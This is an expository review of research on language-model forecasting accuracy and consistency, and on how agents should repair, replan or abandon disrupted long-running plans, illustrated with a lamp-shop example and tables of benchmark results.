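Searching for news can partly make up for a missing market price. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater. On 76 market questions, the system's Brier score was 0.116 without search or market prices, 0.085 with search alone, and 0.075 with both. The market price alone scored 0.096. A shop's agent can search too, but the web has much less information about one lamp supplier than about an election.

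### Ten forecasts instead of one

Alur and colleagues found that single runs of their system were unstable. A run might miss an important article or start from a wrong estimate of how often similar events happen. So they ran the system ten times on each question and combined the results.

Averaging forecasts from different runs helps even when no one knows which run is right. Suppose two runs give an event probabilities of 40% and 80%. If the event happens, their squared errors are 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20, while the squared error of the 60% average forecast is 0.16. If the event does not happen, the two runs' squared errors average 0.40, while that of the average forecast is 0.36. Either way, averaging the forecasts reduces the squared error by 0.04, which is the variance of the two forecasts.

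These are the results on 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.118 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.114 |
| A model reads the ten forecasts and writes its own | 0.117 |
| A supervising agent also searches to settle disagreements | 0.113 |
| Full system, with a statistical correction | 0.108 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.111 |

A model that only read the ten forecasts did worse than their simple average because it gave too much weight to outliers. The supervising agent looked for the facts on which the runs disagreed and replaced the average only when it was highly confident in its revision.

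The last step, called extremization, pushes forecasts away from 50%. Alur and colleagues found that models were too cautious about events in the world, although agents tend to overrate their own chances of success. The correction raises the odds to the power of √3, so a 70% forecast (odds of 2.33 to 1) becomes 81% (4.34 to 1).

The correction can change a plan. In the shop's monthly choice of supplier, B is better if the chance that A's price rise will last is above 37.5%. Extremization turns a forecast of 40% into 33%, so the shop would order from A instead of B. If the original 40% was accurate, the correction makes the shop pick the worse supplier.

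The system did worse on a harder set of 1,610 questions from active betting markets, scoring 0.126 against 0.111 for the market price. A weighted average of the system's forecasts and the market price scored 0.106, better than either alone, so the forecasts contained information that the price did not.

Both tests used events that had already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, found none that had been tested rigorously enough to rule out leaked answers or chance.

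Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of their search results contained information about the outcome, and their score barely changed when they treated the suspect questions as pure guesses. In a live test on 64 markets, the system scored 0.100 and the market price scored 0.111, but the sample was too small to show which was more accurate.

### How far ahead do the tests look?

Some ForecastBench questions have dates as late as 2050, but researchers can score a forecast only after the outcome is known. The questions that Alur and colleagues scored had all resolved by June 2025, within a year of the July 2024 round. The superforecasters answered 90 market questions in that round, and only 57 of those questions had resolved by August 2026.

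Scores for new systems cover even shorter periods. A system joins the main leaderboard 50 days after it submits its forecasts. Cassi's leading entry has 10 May 2026 in its name, so when the institute announced parity in mid-July, the entry's score could only cover forecasts up to about ten weeks ahead. The result is therefore little evidence of how accurate forecasts would be over a year-long plan.

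Little direct evidence shows how accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested models on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, and accuracy fell gradually from month to month. The models received news articles published up until a month before each event, so the decline mainly reflects the growing time since their training data ended, rather than the time since the latest news they saw. The months are also harder to compare because each had different questions, and August had only 47.

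A better test would use the same question at several time horizons. ForecastBench's data questions would allow this, because many require forecasts of the same quantity for several dates.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

Checking long-range forecasts against outcomes takes years, but contradictions between forecasts can be spotted immediately. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that company A will raise its price this year and a 50% chance that it will not. A trader who relied on these figures would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if the price rises, and 50p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. Someone who sells the trader both tickets collects £1.10 and pays out £1 whatever the company does, a guaranteed profit that economists call arbitrage.

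Forecasts for different dates can have the same problem. The probability that A raises its price by June cannot be lower than the probability that it does so by March, because any rise by March is also a rise by June. If a model gives 40% for March and 30% for June, a bettor can sell the March ticket for 40p, buy the June ticket for 30p and keep the 10p difference. If the price rises by March, the two payouts cancel. If it rises between March and June, the bettor wins another £1.

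Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a test with ten kinds of check. They score each contradiction by the profit that a bettor could guarantee against an automated market using the model's probabilities as prices. For an event with forecast p and its opposite with forecast r, the score is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r)).

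This score is zero when p and r add up to 1, and about 0.01 for forecasts of 60% and 50%. The researchers counted any score of 0.01 or more as a failure. On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the checks on an event and its opposite, and 27% of those where one event implies another, as in the March and June example.

Researchers have published 3,000 checks built from questions that resolve by 2028. These make it possible to compare models on long-range forecasts years before the outcomes are known. However, a model that answers 50% to every question would pass several of the checks, including the one that tests whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

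### Does removing contradictions make forecasts more accurate?

Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent models tended to be more accurate, but the strength of the link varied by consistency check. It was strongest for conditional probabilities, where the chance of A times the chance of B given A should equal the chance of both. Violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores on market questions and 0.71 on questions from news articles, where a higher Brier score means a less accurate forecast. For the rule that the chances of an event and its opposite should add up to one, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Better models may be both more consistent and more accurate, so these correlations do not show that removing contradictions would improve forecasts.

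In one test, adjusting GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions made them more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve their consistency on other checks or their accuracy.

Training a model to forecast more accurately does not reliably remove contradictions from its forecasts. Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster, a small model based on Qwen3-8B, on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles, and it became more accurate and better calibrated. On the consistency checks by Paleka and colleagues, the paper's detailed results give a 15% drop in the average arbitrage score, which measures inconsistency, and a 4% drop in a second such measure, but its main text gives 44% and 19%. The model's score for opposites got 46% worse.

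Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, introduced a method that improves both accuracy and consistency. For each question, one model writes related questions, such as the opposite event or a series of increasingly broad events. GPT-5.1 searches the web, then writes a forecast and an explanation for each question. A smaller model, trained on past outcomes, uses all the forecasts and explanations to revise the probabilities. Its training rewards accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts.

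The researchers tested the method on 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. The table shows changes from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, and negative numbers are improvements. The last column measures errors in sets of forecasts that should add up to 100%.

| Method | Brier score | Failure to add up to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| Full method without the reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
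| Full method without the explanations | −2.7% | −82% |
| Smallest adjustment that removes all contradictions | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |

Removing contradictions alone did little to improve accuracy. Most of the gain depended on the explanations, and dropping the reward for consistency did not significantly change the Brier score. The full method was not significantly more accurate than an average of ten runs, but it was much more consistent.

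The shop example shows why the smallest adjustment helps so little. Suppose the model gives a 50% chance that A raises its price by March and 40% by June. The smallest adjustment makes both 45%. If the true chances are 30% and 40%, this improves the March forecast but makes the correct June forecast worse. The adjustment cannot increase the total squared error over a set of linked forecasts, because the real outcomes are always consistent, but it can worsen the forecast that matters to the plan. Choosing which forecast to change requires looking at the evidence behind each.

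Extremization had helped the AIA Forecaster, but in this test it made the Brier score 1.7% higher, which is worse. A correction that improves one system's forecasts can worsen another's, so it needs checking against recent outcomes.

### How a forecast should change when news arrives

A long plan needs forecasts that move with the evidence. Suppose the model gives a 40% chance that A will raise its price by June, and A will publish its costs next week. If the report is equally likely to move the forecast to 60% or to 20%, the average is still 40%. If the model could already expect the average to be 50%, it should say 50% now. For a rational forecaster, the expected next change is therefore always zero:

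E[pₜ₊₁ − pₜ | everything known at t] = 0.

Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale. An individual forecast can still drift. As months pass without a price rise, the forecast chance of one by June falls slightly, and the occasional jump to 100% when A does raise its price balances these small falls. Bias can be detected only across many forecasts, as predictable changes.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested for one such pattern. A second model read each step of a model's reasoning and rated how likely the text made the event seem. The researchers then fitted a straight line that predicts the change in belief from the starting belief:

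change = M × starting belief + constant.

The slope M is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero. A positive score means that high forecasts tend to rise relative to low ones, so reasoning reinforces the initial view. With a score of 0.1, the gap between a forecast that starts at 80% and one that starts at 20% widens by 6 percentage points on average.

The test covered six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and three subjects: future events, contested opinions and which academic papers to accept. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 per step for future events and 0.103 for contested opinions. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall. When two copies of a model debated future events, no score differed significantly from zero.

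Reasoning can improve a forecast and still produce a positive score. If the first forecast was too cautious, moving it further from 50% would improve it, as extremization did for the AIA Forecaster. But settings with scores further from zero also tended to have worse Brier scores, which suggests that initial caution does not fully explain the positive scores. The test examined only the models' own reasoning, not their response to new evidence.

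Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, tested how models revise their forecasts in response to news. Using 1,613 pairs of forecasting questions and news articles, they asked models for a probability before and after reading the article. They compared each change with the change in the average forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The models usually changed their forecasts too little. The best model matched the direction of the human change (up, down or none) in only 35% of cases.

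This figure probably understates the models' ability. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so they could not show a shift of one or two percentage points, while any shift by the human forecasters counted. When asked only whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged, the best model agreed with the humans in 49% of cases. Giving it all the earlier articles as well reduced this to 44%. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so stronger ones may do better.

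*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) recorded the probabilities that two versions of an agent called DeepForecaster gave as they looked for their own evidence on each question. Their forecasts generally improved between the first record and the last, although one version gained little in the final quarter of its research. In one case, the agent had to predict whether a price would reach $188 in a certain week. After finding a report of a high of $189.33, it gave a probability of 98%. It then learned that only prices after the market's creation counted, and lowered its forecast to 58%, 47% and finally 45%.

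Three falls in a row could mean that the agent reacted too slowly to the rule, or that it found new evidence each time. To tell which, researchers would need to check, across many questions, whether an agent's first revision predicts the direction of its next one.

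## When should a disrupted plan be repaired, replaced or abandoned?

Events can disrupt even a well-founded plan. Suppose the lamp shop's agent has planned a summer sale, and supplier A closes in May. The agent can repair the plan by ordering similar lamps from supplier B and leaving the rest of the plan unchanged. It can replan, working out from scratch what to sell, when and at what price. Or it can abandon the sale and hand the problem to the owner.

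An agent that replans after every disturbance has to do the planning again each time, and everyone who relied on the old plan has to adjust. If the agent is planning a lamp promotion for a shop, for example, the owner may already have approved a budget, and a printer may have started on the leaflets. An agent that never replans avoids this extra work but may end up advertising lamps the shop cannot get.

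### Bold and cautious agents

Researchers studied this choice long before language models could plan. A cautious agent reconsiders its plan at every opportunity, while a bold one carries out the whole plan before it reconsiders. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, compared the two in several kinds of environment, with each agent's policy fixed in advance.

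*Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001) describes an agent that decides before each action whether to reconsider its plan. It reconsiders only if it estimates that the benefit of stopping to think outweighs the time lost. In Tileworld, a simulated environment that changes while the agent works, it did better than agents with fixed policies for when to reconsider. However, the agent had to know how its environment tended to change, and that pattern had to stay the same.

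In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) studied how similar a revised plan is to the original, which they called "stability". Their repair program kept more of the old plan than replanning from scratch did, and could find a working plan more efficiently.

### How often a language model should replan

Language models also do worse if they replan too often. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B play Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and search a network it could only partly see. The model wrote a new plan at every step, at longer fixed intervals, or never. It did best at intermediate intervals in both settings. In the network search, it backtracked most when it planned at every step. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar trend. Both models are now old, and the best interval for current ones may differ.

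Telling the models to plan only when necessary was unreliable, because they tended to plan either always or never. Training worked better. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned when to plan scored 0.387 in the game Crafter, slightly higher than the 70-billion-parameter model's 0.379, and wrote 85% fewer tokens. The smaller model had also practised the game, so better timing explains only part of its score.

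A new plan is more useful when the agent has learned something since making the last one. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that agents completed significantly more of their subgoals after exploring a website and replanning once. Their new plans resembled human-written plans less, with the share of matching steps falling from 79.6% to 65.0% for plans in ordinary language. Similarity to a human plan was therefore a poor guide to whether the agent could carry the plan out.

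### Three ways to rescue a trip

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on travel itineraries that had become unworkable because a flight, hotel or attraction was no longer available. Each method received the old itinerary and a list of the unavailable items, so it did not need to detect the change.

The test had 500 cases with one disruption. In 375 of them, a valid trip was still possible. In the other 125, a conflict over a required hotel made the request impossible, and the right response was to report this. Another 200 cases had two or three disruptions at once, and all of them had a solution.

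For full replanning, a language model turned the traveller's request into a list of requirements. A fixed program then used Z3, a solver that searches for values satisfying a set of logical constraints, to build a new trip without using the old one. For hierarchical repair, a program called IPyHOPPER divided the trip into tasks and smaller tasks, replaced the part containing the failure, and moved up a level if that didn't work. This method used no language model. For local editing, a language model added, replaced or deleted items in the old itinerary, within a limited number of rounds.

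These are the results with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the language model:

| Measure | Full replanning | Hierarchical repair | Local editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, one disruption | 97.0% | 96.8% | 87.8% |
| Changes to the trip | 6.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Old trip preserved | 65% | 93% | 93% |
| Success, several disruptions | 93.0% | 89.0% | 67.0% |
| Changes to the trip | 9.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Old trip preserved | 57% | 87% | 86% |
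| Tokens per case, several disruptions | 1,594 | 0 | 67,631 |
| Median time, several disruptions | 4.5 s | 2.3 s | 30.8 s |

No method was best on every measure. With one disruption, replanning solved just one more case than hierarchical repair, but it changed far more of the trip. On the 346 trips that both methods rescued, replanning made 6.8 changes on average and repair made one, so the difference was not due to replanning solving harder cases.

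Hierarchical repair was usually the fastest method, but it sometimes reached its five-minute limit. With several disruptions, these timeouts made up 12 of its 22 failures. Local editing made few changes to the plan but used the most tokens, so a small edit can still take a lot of computation to find.

The language model also affected the ranking. With several disruptions, replanning succeeded in 85.5% of cases using DeepSeek V4 Flash and 84.0% using Qwen 3.8 Flash, both below hierarchical repair's 89.0%. With DeepSeek, replanning fixed more of the solvable single-disruption trips than local editing did (338 versus 318 of 375), but it detected only 85 of the 125 impossible requests, while local editing detected all of them.

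The replanner may have changed so much because it had no instruction to keep the old trip. Yuan and colleagues describe, but did not test, an ideal method that finds the valid trip with the fewest changes. A solver with that goal might preserve much more of the trip while still considering all of it. The three methods also had different time limits and could consider different replacements, so the results compare these particular programs rather than repair and replanning in general.

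### When damage is too deep to repair

*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) proposes a general rule for choosing among these options. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, a firm that invests in AI, and ran no experiments with agents. The paper supports the rule with a short derivation that readers can check.

Suppose a disruption damages a share d of the actions remaining in a plan. The agent can then expect:

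repair = V − Δ(d) − c(d) − σ × (actions that repair changes)

replanning = V − C − σ × (actions that replanning changes)

abandoning = W

V is the value of the best plan still available, and Δ(d) is the quality lost by repairing the old plan instead of finding the best one. Repairing the old plan takes resources c(d), and making a new plan takes C. σ is the loss each changed action causes for the people and systems that relied on the old plan. W is the value of the alternative, such as handing the task to a person.

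Repair becomes a worse option as the damage to a plan grows, because it takes more work, lowers the plan's quality more and changes more actions. The value of replanning does not depend on the damage, so if replanning becomes better than repair at some level of damage, it stays better at all higher levels.

Take a plan with 10 actions. Replanning costs 3 and changes seven of them. Repair costs 2d, loses 4d in quality and changes 5d actions. Repair is the better choice when

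6d + 5σd < 3 + 7σ,

which is when d is below (3 + 7σ) / (6 + 5σ). If changes are free (σ = 0), the threshold is 0.5, so the agent should replan when more than half of the plan is damaged. At a price of 0.2 per changed action, the threshold rises to about 0.63. At 1.5 or more, replanning is never better than repair.

The disruption caused by changing a plan depends on who relies on it. A research agent causes almost no disruption when it drops one line of web search for another, since nobody was waiting for the abandoned search. Changing the dates of the shop's sale causes more, because it requires new leaflets.

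This penalty matters more when planning takes less effort. If the effort of making a new plan in the example falls from 3 to almost nothing, the threshold with σ = 0 also falls to almost nothing, and the agent should replan after nearly every disturbance. With σ = 0.2, it should still repair damage to up to a fifth of the plan. Tewari therefore recommends that designers penalize agents for the changes they make. Otherwise, an agent that can plan easily has no reason to avoid disrupting other people's work.

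Abandoning the plan is best when handing the task to the owner is worth more than either repairing or replanning. Suppose V is 10 and σ is 0.2. Replanning is then worth 10 − 3 − 1.4 = 5.6. If handing over the task is worth 6, the agent should never replan. It should repair the plan when 10 − 7d is greater than 6, so when damage is below about 0.57, and otherwise hand over the task.

### How one failure spreads

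The damage depends on how the actions are connected. In a fully serial plan, each action relies on the one before. If the first of ten actions fails, the agent has to check all ten, but if the last one fails, it has to check only that one. A random failure therefore affects 5.5 actions on average, or 0.55 of the plan. If the same ten actions form two independent chains of five, a failure affects three actions on average, or 0.30 of the plan. For any plan of n actions, the average number affected is

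1 + R / n,

where R is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or through others. R is 45 for the serial plan and 20 for the two chains.

Consider an agent that knows one action has failed but not which one. Every cost in the example rises in a straight line with the damage, so the agent can base its choice on the average:

| Plan | Average damage | Best response, σ = 0 | Best response, σ = 0.2 |
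|---|---|---|---|
| Ten actions in series | 0.55 | Replan | Repair |
| Two chains of five | 0.30 | Repair | Repair |

Only the serial plan's best response changes with the price.

The agent could also find out which action failed before deciding. With σ = 0, repairing the serial plan costs 0.6 to 2.4 less than replanning if one of the last four actions failed. Knowing which action failed saves an average of 0.6 across all ten possible failures, so a check is worthwhile if it costs less than that. For the two chains, the check saves nothing, because the damage never exceeds 0.5 and replanning is never better.

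Counting every dependent action can exaggerate the damage. If B sells an identical lamp, the shop has to change its order but not its prices or leaflets. Similarly, in the travel results, successful hierarchical repairs after a single disruption changed exactly one item on average, even though a new flight could upset the rest of a trip. An agent that treated everything after the flight as damaged might have replaced the whole trip unnecessarily.

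### Repeated repairs

A long plan may break many times. Since every revision takes some effort, an agent should tolerate small mismatches that it would avoid in a new plan. For example, the shop should not revise its sale plan just because a box of lamps costs 10p more. Tewari also solved the repeated version of the problem numerically. In 22 of 25 cases, it was best to tolerate larger mismatches when disruptions were more frequent, because another disruption would soon undo the benefit of a repair.

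Repairs can also make a plan harder to carry out. A sale that began with one supplier may end up with three, each with its own delivery day. Tewari calls this accumulated difficulty "patch debt". Once the debt is large enough, the agent should replan, even if the latest damage could be repaired. This assumes that every repair adds to the debt, but a repair that simplified the plan would reduce it.

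### Can an agent judge the damage?

To use the threshold, an agent must notice the change and estimate how much of the plan it affects. Errors matter only if they put the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. In the example with σ = 0, an agent that estimates damage of 0.3 when the true figure is 0.4 still makes the right choice. If the true figure is 0.8, the agent chooses a repair that costs 4.8, including lost quality, when a new plan would have cost 3.

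Language models often misjudge such failures. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, gave nine models 400 tasks and made a tool fail at a chosen point. Some failures produced an error message and others returned plausible but wrong data. Some affected only one call, so trying again was enough. After a permanent failure, the agent had to find another route or, if there was none, stop. The researchers also tried a prompt that warned of possible failures and suggested ways to recover. These are the shares of tasks completed by two of the models:

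| Failure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | | 71% | |
| Error message, temporary | 49% | 76% | 60% | 65% |
| Error message, permanent | 27% | 40% | 30% | 43% |
| Wrong data, temporary | 6% | 28% | 7% | 43% |
| Wrong data, permanent | 6% | 25% | 9% | 34% |

The models had trouble choosing a response even when they could see the failure. With the warning, the nine models made a valid recovery from an average of 81% of temporary failures with an error message, but only 38% of permanent ones. Greater general ability may not solve this. Among the six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in success on undisturbed tasks, but only 4.9 points in recovery.

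An agent can also damage a sound plan by trying to repair it. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, studied agents that check a plan, repair it if the check fails, and repeat. Suppose 90% of an agent's plans are sound. Its check wrongly rejects 20% of sound plans and catches 70% of faulty ones. Repair ruins half of the rejected sound plans and fixes 40% of the rejected faulty ones. One round then ruins 9% of all plans (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5) and fixes 2.8% (0.1 × 0.7 × 0.4), so the share of sound plans falls to about 84%. After five rounds, it is about 75%. If only half of the plans had been sound at the start, the same process would have increased the share of sound plans.

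Wu and colleagues estimate these four error rates and use them to decide when to stop. In a deliberately difficult test on school maths problems, their rule raised the share of correct final answers by 60.6 percentage points compared with always repairing five times, and used an average of 0.72 rounds. The rule becomes unreliable when the check barely distinguishes good plans from bad ones. In that case, they suggest keeping the current plan unless the check clearly favours the new one.

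The threshold also depends on factors that an agent may not know. A harness can log the time and tokens that repairs and new plans use. But measuring how much quality is lost by patching requires trying both responses to the same disruption, and someone has to judge how much a change of plan would inconvenience other people. Agents that overrate their chances of success may also overrate their repairs and keep patching for too long.

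In the basic version of the theory, Tewari assumes that replanning always finds the best available plan. This assumption favours replanning. Tests by Paglieri and colleagues show that it can be wrong, since some agents did worse when they planned at every step. In an extended version, both repair and replanning can fail. This version still has a single threshold, but the agent needs to know its chance of success with each option.

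### Testing the threshold on real agents

The travel comparison supports the theory only loosely. Full replanning clearly beat hierarchical repair only when there were several disruptions and the language model was Gemini, the strongest replanner. Tewari would expect replanning to do best under these conditions, because several disruptions do deeper damage and a stronger replanner is more likely to produce a plan that works. But Tewari matched these results to the theory by judgement, without measuring the damage to each trip or estimating the costs.

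To test this directly, researchers could save an agent's state just after a disruption and run it many times from that point, with instructions to repair the plan, replan or hand over the task. They could use serial and parallel plans of the same size, break different actions in each, and charge different prices for changes. They could then estimate the costs from some of the disruptions and use those estimates to predict the best response to the others. The tasks Zhu and colleagues built would be a good starting point because the dependencies between actions are already known.

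The agents should also choose for themselves whether to repair, replace or abandon the plan, both with and without being told the true damage. If they chose well only when told, they would need better diagnosis rather than a better rule. The theory predicts that repair stops being the best choice after fewer broken actions in a serial plan than in a parallel one, so it would be in doubt if the number were the same for both.

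## Which methods keep long-running work tied to current evidence?

An agent needs information about what has changed to choose sensibly between repairing a plan and replacing it. Agents tend to gather information early and then stop looking, as they did in LiveGeo's simulated city trips. Developers have tried to correct this by scheduling reviews, storing facts outside the prompt, making agents act on their uncertainty, and training models to update their beliefs.

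### A strategy review every morning

An agent that rethinks its strategy after every action can drift from one idea to the next, while one that never rethinks it will miss changes. In *RetailBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried a compromise in a simulated supermarket. The store sells up to 96 products, each available from five suppliers, and demand is based on sales records from a real supermarket chain. Orders take up to seven days to arrive, and stock can expire. The simulation can run for more than a thousand days but ends early if the store fails to pay its rent for five days in a row.

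The Evolving Strategy and Execution framework splits each simulated day in two. In the morning, the agent rereads its strategy, checks stock, recent sales, customer ratings and supplier prices, and looks for significant changes. It then keeps or revises the strategy, but cannot yet place orders or change prices. The harness saves a structured list that includes the supplier for each product and the products to watch, along with proposed actions and the agent's general aims in plain sentences. Later in the day, the agent places orders and sets prices. It can depart from the proposed actions if new data justify it, but it cannot edit the strategy until the next morning.

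The review starts each day whether or not anything has changed, so the agent will learn of a supplier's price rise only if it looks up that supplier's prices.

The researchers compared the framework with three simpler agents in the easiest version of the store, which has five product categories, 10,000 in cash and a daily rent of 250. The results are averages over GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 and GPT-5.2. The hand-written rules use information the agents cannot see.

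| Agent | Days survived | Items sold per day | Daily income | Stock that expired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolving Strategy and Execution | 62.6 | 297 | 217 | 5.6% |
| Reflection at the end of each day | 59.1 | 220 | 190 | 9.8% |
| Reflection after each action | 53.1 | 224 | 171 | 6.8% |
| Plan-and-Act (separate planner and executor) | 53.7 | 242 | 137 | 1.2% |
| Hand-written rules | 180 | 674 | 729 | 2.7% |

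The framework's lead over daily reflection in days survived came entirely from GPT-5.2, which lasted 81 days with the framework and 64 with daily reflection. The other two models lasted slightly longer with daily reflection. GPT-5.2's average equals its longest run under every framework, so its figures may each come from one run rather than the three the researchers describe. Across all eight models in the study, stores lasted 56 days with the framework and 51 with daily reflection, and daily income was 23% higher with the framework.

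These results are poor in absolute terms. A store that bought and sold nothing could pay its rent from its opening cash for 40 days and would close on day 45. The framework kept the average store open only 11 days longer. In the hardest version, which starts with 50,000 in cash and charges 1,000 a day in rent, an idle store would last 55 days, while the seven models tested on it averaged about 45.

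Only the hardest version includes news events and changes in suppliers' prices and quality, and the researchers ran only their own framework on it. The comparison with simpler agents therefore does not show that a morning review helps an agent adapt to such changes. Models lasted nearly as long with these changes as in a similar store without them (45.5 and 46.5 days), partly because many stores closed before the news had time to affect sales.

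A regular review can also miss evidence or preserve a mistake. In *RetailBench* (2026), models checked stock for the products in their strategies on 95% of days but read those products' customer reviews on only 13%, although reviews affect demand. The saved strategies repeatedly included fourteen product numbers that did not exist. The models' choices of products and suppliers also changed considerably from day to day, even in the easiest store. The paper's June revision reports selected runs that show the strongest behaviour observed, so those results may overstate how well the agents perform.

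### Keeping the evidence outside the prompt

A saved strategy is of limited use if the facts behind it get lost. Keeping everything in the prompt is not a good solution, since Zhao's experiments showed that extra input alone can lower accuracy. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness for everyday jobs such as researching a topic online and writing a report. During these jobs, an agent may lose evidence it found earlier or a formatting rule by the time it starts to write.

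The harness saves the original request and divides the work into at most six subtasks. At the end of each subtask, the agent passes on a short answer and the files it produced, but not the full record of how it got them. The harness also summarises long web pages. When the conversation reaches 90% of its permitted length, the harness replaces the older parts with a summary and keeps the instructions, the request and the latest actions. The model then checks the finished work against the original request and fixes whatever falls short.

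The researchers tested this harness on 104 tasks with the model GLM-5.2, turning some parts off, and published the results in August 2026:

| Harness | Score (maximum 1) | Average time | Tasks that scored zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subtasks or final check | 0.771 | 27.6 min | 9 |
| Subtasks only | 0.804 | 38.1 min | 3 |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 29.7 min | 2 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 min | 5 |

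The final check added 3.3 percentage points and took about two minutes. Adding subtasks as well gained another 1.7 points but took 24 more minutes. On 17 of the tasks, the harness with only the final check scored higher than the full harness. Zheng and colleagues left the memory features on throughout, because without them agents ran out of room or lost information and could not finish. The test therefore doesn't show how much each memory feature contributes.

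Accurate notes can also go out of date. In Ren and Zhang's tests, agents with notes did far worse than agents without them once the data had changed. A note that says only "buy from A" gives no sign of how old it is or what it was based on. A fuller record could look like this invented one for the lamp shop:

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Supplier A charges £8 a lamp |
| Source | A's price list |
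| Date checked | 5 January |
| Confidence | 98% that the price will be the same in a month |
| When to recheck | Before each order, and when any invoice shows a different price |

The date matters because the claim becomes less certain with time. If A changes its price in 2% of months, a price the agent checked a month ago has a 98% chance of still being right. After a year, the chance is 78% (0.98¹²). The agent can use the source to recheck the claim and to find every other claim that came from the same price list.

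How often to recheck depends on how much a mistake would cost. If supplier A's price has doubled to £16, ordering from A instead of supplier B loses £500 in a month. If the chance of such a rise is 2%, a monthly check is worth up to £10, which far outweighs the effort of opening a price list.

The harness should run the recheck itself, because agents may ignore a standing instruction to do so, as most did in Xu and colleagues' tests. Records like this one are a design suggestion that Zheng and colleagues did not test.

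### The world moves on while the agent waits

An agent on a long job spends much of its time waiting. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order, and waits three weeks for the goods. During these waits, the computer running the agent may restart, and messages may arrive late, twice or not at all.

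Durable execution lets a program recover from a crash by recording the result of every step that involves the outside world. The program restarts from the beginning, but it takes the results of completed steps from the record instead of repeating them. It soon reaches the point where it stopped, with the same information it had before.

Saved information may no longer be true. Prakash warns that "durable is not the same as correct", and that a supplier may raise its price even after the agent has placed an order. Suppose supplier A quotes £8 on Monday and raises its price on Wednesday. If the agent's computer restarts on Thursday, the software restores Monday's quote. To get the current price, the program needs a new step that requests another quote from A after the wait, because rerunning the old step only returns the recorded answer.

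Retries can also duplicate orders. If the program crashes after A receives an order but before the software records it, the program will send the order again when it restarts. Giving each order a unique number lets A recognise the duplicate.

Reminders to recheck have to survive restarts too. According to *long running agents*, Cloudflare's guide for developers who run agents on its servers, saved data and schedules survive a restart, but timers held in memory do not. Waits there can last from seconds to months. A reminder to check A's price next month therefore belongs in the saved schedule.

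### Making agents act on their doubts

Scheduled checks catch only the problems that someone expected. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, January 2026) uses the model's stated uncertainty to decide when to check again. At each step, the agent proposes an action, rates its confidence from 0 to 1, and explains any uncertainty. The harness keeps the rating and the explanation in the prompt. If the shop's agent reports low confidence in a supplier at step 3, the reason is still in its prompt when it places an order at step 10.

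When confidence falls below a threshold, usually set at 0.8 or higher, the harness discards the proposal and tells the model to address the doubts it listed. The harness collects three new answers and gives each action a the score

S(a) = (sum of the confidence of the answers that chose a) / 3.

Suppose one of three answers is supplier A, with confidence 0.9, and the other two are supplier B, with confidence 0.7 and 0.6. A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.43, so B wins. Because 0.43 is below the threshold, an agent that had been working from only its last few steps receives the full history and reconsiders.

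The researchers tested the method in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online store. Expected calibration error (ECE) here compares the agent's confidence at its last step with whether the run succeeded.

| Method | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld ECE | WebShop success | WebShop ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 63.6% | 0.306 | 29.3% | 0.335 |
| Several samples combined, ignoring doubts | 69.5% | 0.185 | 37.1% | 0.225 |
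| Doubts kept in the prompt | 65.7% | 0.109 | 31.4% | 0.185 |
| Reflection when in doubt | 72.9% | 0.205 | 38.6% | 0.209 |
| Doubts kept and reflection | 74.3% | 0.174 | 42.9% | 0.188 |

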